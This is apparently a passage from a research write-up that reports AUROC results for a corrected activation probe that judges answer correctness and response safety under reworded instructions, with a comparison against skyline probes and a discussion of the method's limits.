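The table gives AUROCs, averaged over 14 model-dataset combinations, for instructions that Jang and colleagues did not use to find E. The skyline is a probe trained with labels under each new instruction. The last column gives the share of the gap between the original probe and the skyline that the correction closed.

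| New instruction | Model's own answer | Original probe | Corrected probe | Skyline | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 98% |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 85% |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 88% |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 96% |

On judgements of whether a response is safe, the corrected probe scored 0.891 under a negated question, and the skyline scored 0.881. The skyline probe is simply the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Jang and colleagues chose this method because more finely tuned probes transferred worse between formats. A tuned probe could do better on the instruction it was trained on, so some of these skylines may be too low.

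The correction needs fewer labels but still needs some, because the original probe requires labels under the ordinary question. A competing method that used labels under two response formats did about as well on the new instructions. The correction probably wouldn't help with the distractions in the GSM8K tests. A professor's opinion is part of the question and stays the same under every instruction, so subtracting the activations would mostly cancel it, and E would not contain the direction that needs removing.
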